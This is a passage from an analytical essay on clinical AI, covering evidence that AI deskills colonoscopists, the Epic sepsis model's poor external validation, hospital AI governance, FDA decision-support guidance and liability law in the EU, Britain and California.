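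Budzyń and colleagues instead think the trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit, because doctors in the trials may have become worse at working without it. Zhou objects that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors who did each trial's unaided colonoscopies had used AI before. She also points out that the Polish detection rates were low compared with the 35% target American doctors now have.

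The fall differed greatly between centres:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on AI-off days | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at centres 1 and 3 could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. But regression to the mean should also have raised the rate at the weakest centres, and the rate fell at all four centres. It may explain why the rate fell further at some centres than at others, but it is a poor explanation of the overall decline.

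In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues call it "hypothesis-generating", which seems right. Sánchez also describes the finding as a signal that needs better studies.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

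| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. This is the strongest evidence against lasting skill loss, but it doesn't rule out some loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors' detection rate runs from roughly 23% to 31%, which includes a fall nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. The study also wouldn't have detected a decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. Since AI didn't raise the experienced doctors' detection rate, they may never have relied on it much.

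Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would be only partly reassuring, because doctors at a hospital that adopts AI permanently will be in the same position as the Polish doctors. They will use the software most days and have to work without it when it fails.

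*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a Japanese study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who already had a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving that rate in colonoscopies done without AI, while the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this robust evidence that AI does not deskill doctors, but notes that the study took place at one centre and that the research team included the software's developers. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of ordinary experience could also have hidden a loss of skill.

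*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, reports that doctors found large adenomas and cancers significantly more often without AI, and cancers more than twice as often. It suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But the patients were matched, not randomly assigned, so the two groups may simply have differed. It would also be surprising if on-screen boxes caused experienced doctors to overlook more than half of all cancers. Still, a steady adenoma detection rate does not prove that doctors are as good as before at finding large adenomas and cancers.

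### Trainees who never acquire the skill

The Polish doctors had already developed their skill, but a trainee who always works with AI might never do so. Xu and colleagues call this *never-skilling*. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who always has a language model list the possible causes of a patient's breathlessness, and so may never learn to tell a heart problem from a lung problem herself.

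The medical evidence for this is thin, and some of it suggests the opposite. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that training with AI improved the quality of doctors' later colonoscopies compared with conventional training. But the study included only six doctors, so the result could reflect differences between them rather than their training. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before they were studied, so they had learned the basics without AI.

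The clearest result comes from outside medicine. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users had particular trouble finding and diagnosing errors, which doctors reviewing AI output must also do. However, the experiment tested learning from a single task, while medical trainees have years of supervised practice to catch up.

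Some skills may not be worth teaching. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, says he used to worry that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need that skill because they can handle many complications without open surgery. A hospital could treat unaided polyp detection the same way if it had a reliable backup for the software, but if the doctor is the backup, she still needs the skill.

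### Keeping the skill but losing the chance to use it

A clinician can also remain capable but have fewer occasions to use her skill. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call one version of this *skill reallocation*. When software reliably finds polyps, doctors may spend less effort searching each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each polyp. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they treat doing so as part of meaningful human control.

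In the MASAI trial, shifting work to AI cut the number of mammogram readings by radiologists by 44%. This gave them far less practice, although the trial did not test whether they became worse at reading mammograms.

Losing authority is harder to measure. Xu and colleagues argue that a doctor may keep the formal power to override a language model while its fluent account of the case narrows the possibilities she considers. They present this as a hypothesis to test, and it predicts that doctors who see the AI's account first will come up with fewer diagnoses of their own. The refusals by doctors to prescribe opioids to patients with worrying records are better evidence of lost authority, but the law also gave those doctors reasons for caution.

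### What the role contains besides detection

Besides finding an adenoma, a doctor has to ask about the patient's other illnesses, help a frail patient weigh the risks of removing the growth, explain her advice and take responsibility for it. These tasks overlap with the epistemic, relational and phronetic responsibilities that Omeljančiuk and colleagues describe.

In *Many roads lead to Rome*, Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) analysed 24 interviews in which physicians at Ghent University Hospital thought aloud about imaginary decision-support systems. Most were happy to give up administrative work but had doubts about automating diagnosis or the choice of treatment. Many said, for quite different reasons, that the physician should keep "final responsibility".

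Some of their reasons fit the theory of meaningful human control well. One physician said that the AI shows only one way to treat a patient, but that patients benefit from the treatment their doctor knows best. A surgeon's experience with a technique is a good reason to choose it, so a system that ignores that experience has a tracking problem. Others wanted to know why the AI had made a suggestion before following it, which is close to the understanding that tracing requires.

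Other reasons had little to do with responsibility. One physician, who objected to software that could block their decisions, said, "I always want to do what I want." A doctor can have that freedom without understanding the system or accepting blame for its effects. The physicians also almost never explicitly mentioned patient autonomy or fairness. That may be because the researchers asked them about software, and few of the physicians had much experience with such systems. Still, the omission is a reason not to assume that doctors who keep the final say will use it to bring in the patient's values.

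Liu and colleagues propose a division of labour in which "AI treats the chart" while "humans treat the patient". The two jobs are hard to separate. A doctor who cannot tell a heart problem from a lung problem won't know what to ask a breathless patient, and she can't justify a treatment if she can't judge the evidence for it. Losing diagnostic skill could therefore make her worse at the human part of the job too.

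### More time for each patient, or more patients

Optimists expect AI to free clinicians for these conversations, while pessimists expect it to leave them approving its outputs. Both can cite MASAI, whose published results show that radiologists' workload fell, but the optimists also need evidence that clinicians used the saved time to talk to patients.

Hospitals may well use the time AI saves to see more patients rather than to give each one a longer conversation. When the suspension of screening freed capacity at the Polish centres, they used it to shorten their waiting lists, which is a good use of the time. In Ghent, almost all the physicians expected AI to make clinical practice more efficient, but one came to doubt it, saying "I fear that our work is never done."

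A trial could test the two predictions by randomly assigning clinics to use AI or not, then recording the length of consultations and the number of patients per doctor. Researchers could also check how often something the patient said changed the plan, and whether doctors could justify their decisions without looking at the AI's output. If the optimists are right, consultations in the AI clinics should become longer or better. If doctors see more patients, ask them fewer questions and can't explain the results, AI is eroding the doctor's role even if diagnoses become more accurate.

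### Remedies for skill loss

Doctors could form their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Liu and colleagues describe DEFT-AI, a supervision method in which trainees state their reasoning first. Forming a judgement first did not reliably protect physicians in the study of rare blood diseases from bad advice, but that study did not test whether the habit preserves skill over years. Xu and colleagues also say the benefit of thinking first still needs testing.

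Another proposal is regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the system off, and Xu and colleagues propose protected exercises they call "Reasoning Cleanrooms". The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that this is enough. After AI was introduced, its doctors did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without it, far more unaided practice than most hospitals would schedule, and their unaided detection rate was still lower than before. If AI caused the decline, switching it off on some days did not prevent the decline. Practice without AI might work better if doctors got feedback on what they had missed.

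Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, which is worth doing because a combined figure could hide a decline in unaided skill. But these audits need large samples. If a doctor's true detection rate is 28%, her result over 100 unaided colonoscopies could easily be anywhere from 19% to 37%, so that sample is too small to reveal a fall of six points. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the AI arrived and another 820 from afterwards, so it has to start counting before it switches the software on.

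## Whether developers and hospitals can answer for the systems they supply and run

A doctor cannot easily count her own misses, and she cannot see how a model performs on patients she never meets. If control over clinical AI is shared along a tracing chain, developers and hospitals must supply that information.

### A fault in the choice of target

Developers are sometimes the only people well placed to prevent an error, as with the American algorithm that used health costs as a measure of need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

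The developers built this tracking failure into the software when they chose what it would predict. The hospitals wanted to help patients with the greatest needs, but the software responded to cost.

A nurse in the programme had little chance of noticing the bias. The patients she met had real needs, so each selection looked reasonable, and she never met the people the software had passed over. A family doctor might have wondered why one of his sickest patients had a low score, but every model produces some surprising scores, and a single one isn't evidence of bias. Someone had to compare the health of many Black and White patients with the same score to see the pattern. Even a hospital that tested the model could have missed the problem if it only checked the predictions against later costs.

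The developers may not have realised that cost was a poor guide to Black patients' needs, but they could have found out, and the tracing condition requires no more understanding than that.

### The Epic sepsis model

Other faults appear only when a hospital compares a model's outputs with what happened to its own patients. Epic Systems includes a sepsis model in the electronic record software it supplies to many American hospitals. The first version, released in 2018, scored each patient from 0 to 100. Epic developed it from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

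*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the Epic model's scores for 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, which was not one of the three health systems whose data Epic used to develop the model. The area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic's own tests had given values between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which pooled outside tests of the model and found a value of 0.65.

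With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the Michigan results work out as follows for every 1,000 hospitalisations:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 66 |
| Patients with an alert | 181 |
| Patients with an alert who developed sepsis | 22 |
| Patients with an alert who did not | 159 |
| Patients with sepsis and no alert | 44 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false. Clinicians had promptly given antibiotics to all but about 5 of the 22 patients it correctly flagged. If a nurse spent ten minutes on each flagged patient, the 181 alerts would take about 30 hours, or six hours for each patient whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

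Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that each health system has to set its own. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company also pointed to the patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Five patients in every 1,000 are worth finding if staff can keep up with the alerts. But a threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed more cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the area under the curve of 0.63, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

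Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how useful the sepsis score was to a doctor who did not yet suspect sepsis. They studied 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. The area under the curve was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also left out scores from after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, it fell to 0.47, no better than guessing. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had already recognised the problem. Doctors sometimes order these tests and treatments for other reasons, so some of the excluded scores may still have been useful.

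### What each person in the chain could have known

Epic had identified sepsis by billing codes, and Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected in Healthcare Innovation that services and hospitals bill differently. Epic could therefore have suspected that its model would work better in some hospitals than in others. It also knew that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so it could have suspected that the model would partly repeat what doctors already thought. It could not have known how large either effect was at Michigan without Michigan's records.

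Because the model came with the record system, a hospital's purchasing committee may never have discussed it. If the committee had asked, it could have read the supplier's documents. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* quotes a statement from Epic that more than 2,300 hospitals have access to its models and documentation. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports the 2021 Michigan paper's complaint about confidential performance documents that had not been peer reviewed. Both statements can be true, because a customer could read Epic's figures but had few independent ones to compare them with.

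Even with accurate figures from three other health systems, the committee could not have been sure how well the model would work in its own. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes later research in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

The informatics team was best placed to check how well the model worked, because it had both the scores and the patients' outcomes. It could have run the model for a few months without showing anyone the scores, then counted the hits, misses and false alarms. The Michigan researchers did a similar count from past records. They didn't need to follow the model's computation, which supports the reliability argument that people can judge a model by its results.

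The ward clinician could notice that most alerts were false. She was much less likely to notice the missed cases, because when a patient without an alert developed sepsis, she treated him and had no prompt to think about the software. Some alerts probably also looked more accurate than they were. If the score rose after she ordered antibiotics, the alert would seem to confirm her judgement, even though it was partly based on that judgement. Sánchez cites the Epic model as a case in which clinicians in routine use did not detect poor performance across a whole group of patients, although they can recognise an obvious contradiction in a single patient.

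The head of informatics was in a position to understand how the model performed, so she could satisfy the 2018 version of tracing if she also accepted responsibility for its use. A hospital that never asked her to check cannot excuse itself by saying it didn't know. But the definition is weak because she could satisfy it without anyone checking the model's results, and patients were not protected until someone did. For a decision to keep a model running, tracing should require someone who has looked at the results.

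### The new version of the model

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in August 2022. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that the new model uses the current international definition of sepsis, which did not exist when the company developed the first model. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it on patients.

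Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had first adjusted it to their own past patients. It did better than the original at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each:

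| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, new version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A hospital cannot rely on another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had adopted MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer.

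Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, the model detected 60% of the remaining 70% of cases, or about 42% of the total. A committee that approved the model because it "catches 60%" would have overestimated the share of all sepsis cases it detects, although doctors may recognise many of the excluded patients quickly without help.

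The model was already in use during the test, which may have improved its results. An alert could lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders counted towards the diagnosis of sepsis. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect on the results less likely. They did not test whether the model saved lives.

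As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Some of these may have tested the old version on their patients and found it works well enough. But given the published results, someone at each organisation still using it should be able to explain why.

### What a governance committee does

Many hospitals now have a committee that decides such questions. Its work includes the following:

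- *Selection.* The committee decides which clinical decision a tool is meant to improve, and asks the supplier what the tool predicts, from which inputs and for which patients.
- *Local validation.* Staff run the tool silently on the hospital's own patients and count its errors before clinicians act on it.
- *Threshold setting.* The committee decides how many false alarms the staff can handle for each extra case they find.
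- *Monitoring.* Staff repeat the count regularly to detect *drift*, a change in accuracy as patients, records or clinical habits change.
- *Updates.* The committee treats a new version as a new tool, and tests it again.
- *Incident reporting.* Clinicians have somewhere to report a suspected error, and someone looks for patterns in the reports.
- *Withdrawal.* A named person can switch the tool off without waiting for the supplier.

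Hospitals can easily choose tools badly when they know the supplier. *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a health system that quickly reviews applications from trusted vendors and reserves comprehensive reviews for higher-risk tools. Spending more effort on riskier tools is sensible, but hundreds of hospitals trusted Epic when they adopted its first sepsis model. The depth of review should depend on what happens to patients if the tool is wrong, whoever supplies it.

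A system's performance can drift even if its software doesn't change. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* mentions a sepsis algorithm whose predictive value dropped significantly because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients. Monitoring a system in use is harder than the original test, because clinicians are now responding to its alerts. If a nurse acts on an alert early enough to prevent sepsis, the records may show a false alarm. A committee that looked only at the false alarm rate might then withdraw a tool that was helping to prevent sepsis.

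An update can also make an old setting dangerous. Hospitals commonly set the first Epic model to send an alert at a score between 5 and 8. A hospital that kept a threshold of 6 after switching to the new version could have sent its staff far too many alerts, because the new version's threshold for catching 60% of cases was 14 even at Michigan.

Incident reports will mostly concern false alarms unless the hospital asks about cases the model missed. When a patient deteriorates from sepsis, the review should record the model's score, even if there was no alert.

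Hospitals find it harder to withdraw a tool once staff rely on it. The 2026 validation team wanted to test both versions silently at the same time but could not, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A committee should therefore decide what would replace a tool before a replacement is needed. For a sepsis model, the replacement might be a nurse's regular check of every patient on the ward.

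### How many hospitals do this

Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of US hospitals said they used predictive models. Healthcare Dive reports that only 61% of those hospitals tested the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% tested them for bias. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that used models from their record vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. In one respect, the vendors' models need local testing more, because a hospital that builds its own model knows how it did so and often has its own patients in the training data.

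The American Hospital Association's 2024 survey shows some improvement. Among hospitals using predictive AI, the share that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% in a year, and the share that had done so for bias rose from 44% to 57%. Two-thirds had a committee or task force specifically for predictive AI. But independent hospitals were far behind those belonging to a group:

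| 2024 | In a hospital group | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Used predictive AI | 86% | 37% |
| Of those, tested models for accuracy | 76% | 41% |
| Tested models for bias | 62% | 31% |
| Monitored models after introducing them | 62% | 38% |

A hospital's size made less difference than whether it belonged to a group. Among hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, 65% tested for accuracy, compared with 74% of those with more than 400.

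These figures probably overstate how carefully hospitals test their models. Only about half of those invited took part, they described their own conduct, and they might have counted a brief look at a supplier's report as a test. Another 15% did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy. The survey usually went to the person in charge of information technology, and if that person does not know, it is doubtful that anyone at the hospital meets the tracing condition. 74% said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating models, which could mean that several groups check each other's work or that each assumes another is doing the evaluation.

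The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons Nong's team gave for hospitals skipping evaluation, including cost, lack of technical staff and the belief that nobody requires it. Small hospitals also have too few cases to evaluate a model reliably, which money cannot solve. A hospital that admits 500 patients a year, 3% of whom develop sepsis, has 15 cases after a full year. If the model catches 9, its estimated sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 36% to 80%, too wide to tell a poor model from a good one. The hospital would need to combine its results with those of similar hospitals, or rely on a larger organisation that does.

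### Guidance, certification and disclosure

The Joint Commission, which sets standards for American hospitals and accredits them, formed a partnership in June 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians (Joint Commission, 2025). That September they published guidance recommending that hospitals adopt AI policies, validate AI tools locally and monitor them, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*. The guidance also covers reporting safety events and assessing bias, but it is not binding (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*).

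A voluntary certification followed in June 2026. Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026) explains that it covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and staff training, but does not evaluate individual AI products or their particular uses. A hospital could therefore earn the certificate while running a poor sepsis model, provided it had procedures that ought to reveal the problem. The certificate is still useful because those procedures matter for every tool the hospital buys later. A stricter certificate might require evidence that the hospital had rejected, adjusted or withdrawn a model because of its own tests.

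Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, says it was the first health system to earn the certification. It tells patients they can ask their care team to explain how AI may support their care. But hospitals that volunteer for certification probably already have well-staffed committees, so certification may do little for the independent hospitals in the survey.

Committees also depend on what suppliers tell them. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule requiring developers of certified health record software to give users information for evaluating the software's AI tools. The rule did not depend on the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. The Association of Health Care Journalists cites a report that rescinding the order halted important transparency requirements. In December 2025 the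 department also proposed removing the 2024 rule's requirements for AI model information. Without such requirements, a hospital has to ask for the information in its contract, and a small hospital has little power to insist.

Disclosure helps more with some faults than with others. A hospital that learned the care-management score predicted cost could have seen the danger by considering which patients less is spent on than their health needs warrant. Learning that the sepsis model used billing codes and antibiotic orders would have given the hospital reason for concern, but it would still have had to test the model to find out how many cases the model missed.

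### Chatbots that the hospital never approved

A committee can only govern the systems it knows about. Xu and colleagues point out that general-purpose language models often start to guide care through "gradual workflow drift", without anyone deciding to deploy them or certifying them as medical devices. A doctor might first use a public chatbot to reword a letter, then to summarise a guideline, and eventually to ask what dose to give a patient.

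Suppose a clinician on a night shift asks a chatbot about a patient with failing kidneys, and it suggests too high a dose. Nobody at the hospital has tested the chatbot on such questions, and the company may have changed the model since she last used it. The patient's record shows what the clinician prescribed but not the chatbot's advice. If two colleagues received the same wrong answer that week, nobody would connect the three cases or know to warn the others.

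The doctor bears more responsibility here than she would for a missed sepsis alert, because she chose the tool and the question herself. To satisfy the tracing condition, she must accept blame and understand what the chatbot can do. Understanding it is harder, because she has no local test, no known error rates for her patients and no colleague whose job is to monitor it.

Xu and colleagues hold institutions responsible for selecting, configuring and supervising the systems they deploy. Not having deployed a chatbot is a poor excuse for a hospital whose managers know that doctors use one, particularly if they have offered no alternative. The chatbot's developer is in a weaker position than Epic was in one respect, because it may not know that a hospital is involved.

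Providing an approved model within the record system is a better option than banning chatbots. The hospital can test the model on typical questions, log its answers and tell doctors when the version changes. A ban would be simple, but doctors might go on using chatbots on their own phones and be less willing to admit it, and some patients at small hospitals with no specialist on duty could lose a useful second opinion. In the 2024 survey, 31.5% of hospitals already had some generative AI in their record systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, though this may include tools that only draft messages and notes.

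Some doctors will still prefer the chatbot they know. The hospital could ask them to note in the record when an outside tool influenced a decision, and promise not to discipline them for the note itself. A pharmacist or an incident reviewer could then use those notes to trace the three wrong doses.

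## Whether the law places liability where control lies

Even if a pharmacist traces three wrong doses to the same chatbot, that does not settle who must compensate the patients. Legal liability is a duty, enforceable in court, to pay damages or accept a penalty. It does not always match moral responsibility. A company may have to pay for a defect that no one at the company was to blame for, and a manager who never asked how well a model worked may deserve blame but never face a claim.

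Holding someone liable does not give anyone meaningful human control. But liability can encourage control if it falls on the people who make the important decisions, because they then have a reason to decide carefully. If it falls on someone with little say, it mostly gives her a reason to protect herself.

### Developers and the FDA's test for decision support

In the United States, whether a regulator examines a tool before it reaches hospitals depends partly on whether clinicians can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria:

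- *No images or signals.* The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- *Medical information.* It works with the kind of information that clinicians discuss about a patient, or with sources such as guidelines and published studies.
- *Support for a professional.* It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- *Independent review.* Its purpose includes letting the professional review the basis of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

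The FDA's latest guidance on this test is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January 2026 and transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). It is not binding, but developers can use it to see which products the agency intends to regulate.

Programs that read X-rays or mammograms are devices because they analyse images. Software that detects sepsis and sends an alert is also a device, even if it uses only the patient's record. The FDA reasons that a clinician in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that urgency makes automation bias worse. A program that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is a device, though one that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can fall outside device regulation. PE-TER, which advised Dr Parker on an emergency patient with a lung clot, would therefore be a device even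 if it did not analyse the scan itself.

In its 2026 guidance, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental move towards deregulation. Still, somebody has to decide that only one option is appropriate, and the doctor often ought to be checking that decision.

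### Whether an opaque model can pass

To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it uses. They should also explain in plain language how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should show relevant facts and point out missing data. Developers may use another approach that lets clinicians review the basis of a recommendation.

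None of this requires a clinician to follow the model's computation, but one example in the guidance shows where opacity becomes a problem. A program uses a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, to list options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the doctor has plenty of time to consider the list. The FDA would still treat the program as a device, because the doctor does not know exactly which information it takes from the record, whether the training cases resemble her patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

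The developers could supply the missing facts about inputs and training cases even if the model stayed opaque, because these facts concern its limits. The influential variables are harder to supply because they are the reasons for a particular output. An opaque model can probably pass if its developers disclose its limits and find a good way to show what influenced each recommendation, but accuracy alone is probably not enough for a model that gives only a score.

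A model that fails the test can still be used, but its developer has to satisfy the FDA as well as the doctor, unless the agency chooses not to enforce its rules. This is a reasonable compromise between the inspection view and the reliability argument, because doctors check the recommendations whose basis they can review and a regulator looks at evidence for the rest.

The criterion is weak because it concerns what developers intend clinicians to be able to do. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but it does not make exemption depend on clinicians catching wrong recommendations. The guidance also sets no test of whether the displayed reasons influenced the output. Spitzer's experiment suggests that a language model might give a doctor plenty to review without making her much better at finding its mistakes.

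The FDA is considering a different approach for devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the agency's August 2026 discussion paper, which suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools and licensing bodies assess doctors. Developers would first test a device's knowledge and safety on benchmarks, then confirm that it works in real or realistic clinical conditions. The FDA's paper is not guidance, but the approach would rely more on results and less on how well a doctor can interpret the model's reasons.

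### Who pays when the software is defective

A developer that avoids device regulation can still be sued. But American courts generally let the maker of a drug or device meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, whom they call a *learned intermediary*. If courts apply this rule to decision support, the information that lets a doctor review a recommendation could also help the developer argue that it gave the doctor fair warning.

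The European Union has gone further towards making developers pay. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that suppliers place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Liability is *strict*, so an injured patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

Several rules in the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive make it easier for a patient injured by an opaque AI system to get compensation from its developer. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either one once the patient shows that it is likely. Under Article 13, the developer's liability to the patient is not reduced because someone else also contributed to the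 injury, such as a doctor who failed to notice the error. National law may still let the developer recover part of the compensation from the doctor or her hospital.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a wrong output does not always amount to a defect. A patient whose disease the eye-screening system missed might have no claim, because its maker had published the error rate and the system worked as described. A child would have a much stronger claim if a model missed their collapsed lung and its supplier had never mentioned that it was developed without children's films.

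The directive may also make hospitals cautious about adapting models. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrains a sepsis model using the supplier's procedure probably avoids this liability, but one that rebuilds the model on its own may not. This seems fair, since the hospital that rebuilds the model controls what it has become.

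Britain has no equivalent. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it defines a product as goods or electricity, and it is uncertain whether software supplied on its own qualifies, a gap Medical Protection pointed out in a 2026 paper. A patient who cannot use strict liability against the supplier has to show that somebody was negligent, and the doctor is usually the easiest person to identify. If the doctor was not negligent, the patient may receive nothing.

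Even where strict liability applies, it does not satisfy tracing by itself, because a company may regard the payments as a cost of doing business.

### California's duty on hospitals

California's AB 1979 puts a duty on the organisations that decide how clinicians use AI. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) records that it became law on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices, and its central requirement became much weaker as it passed through the legislature:

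| Version | What the organisation had to do |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Not use AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement |
| April 2026 | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on the software's output, and that a professional exercises independent judgement when approving a decision based on it |
| Final law | Take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional keeps the ability to exercise independent judgement |

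The March version would have ruled out most of the systems discussed here. The California Hospital Association still opposed the bill in May, arguing that AI tools assist clinicians and save lives (Farouk, *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, 2026). Epic also opposed it, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) reports that opponents complained the bill was too rigid and did not distinguish AI that informs a decision from AI that replaces it.

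Suppose a hospital's rota gives a doctor twenty minutes to do two hours of reviews. Under the April wording, the hospital would have broken the law if she approved the outputs without thinking. Under the final wording, a regulator has to ask whether she was able to think about them and whether the hospital took reasonable steps to make that possible. The hospital should still lose on these facts. But if the doctor had two hours and approved everything in ten minutes, only the April wording would clearly have applied.

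The stricter wording might not have improved matters much. A hospital cannot see whether a doctor is exercising judgement, so it would probably have asked her to tick a box declaring that she had. A doctor who glances at the patient's chart before accepting an output can also say that her decision did not rest solely on the software. The final wording at least focuses on things a hospital controls, such as time, staffing and penalties for disagreeing with the software. Its main weakness is that a policy and a training video could turn out to count as "reasonable steps". The summary of the law also mentions no requirement to measure how often clinicians correct the software's errors.

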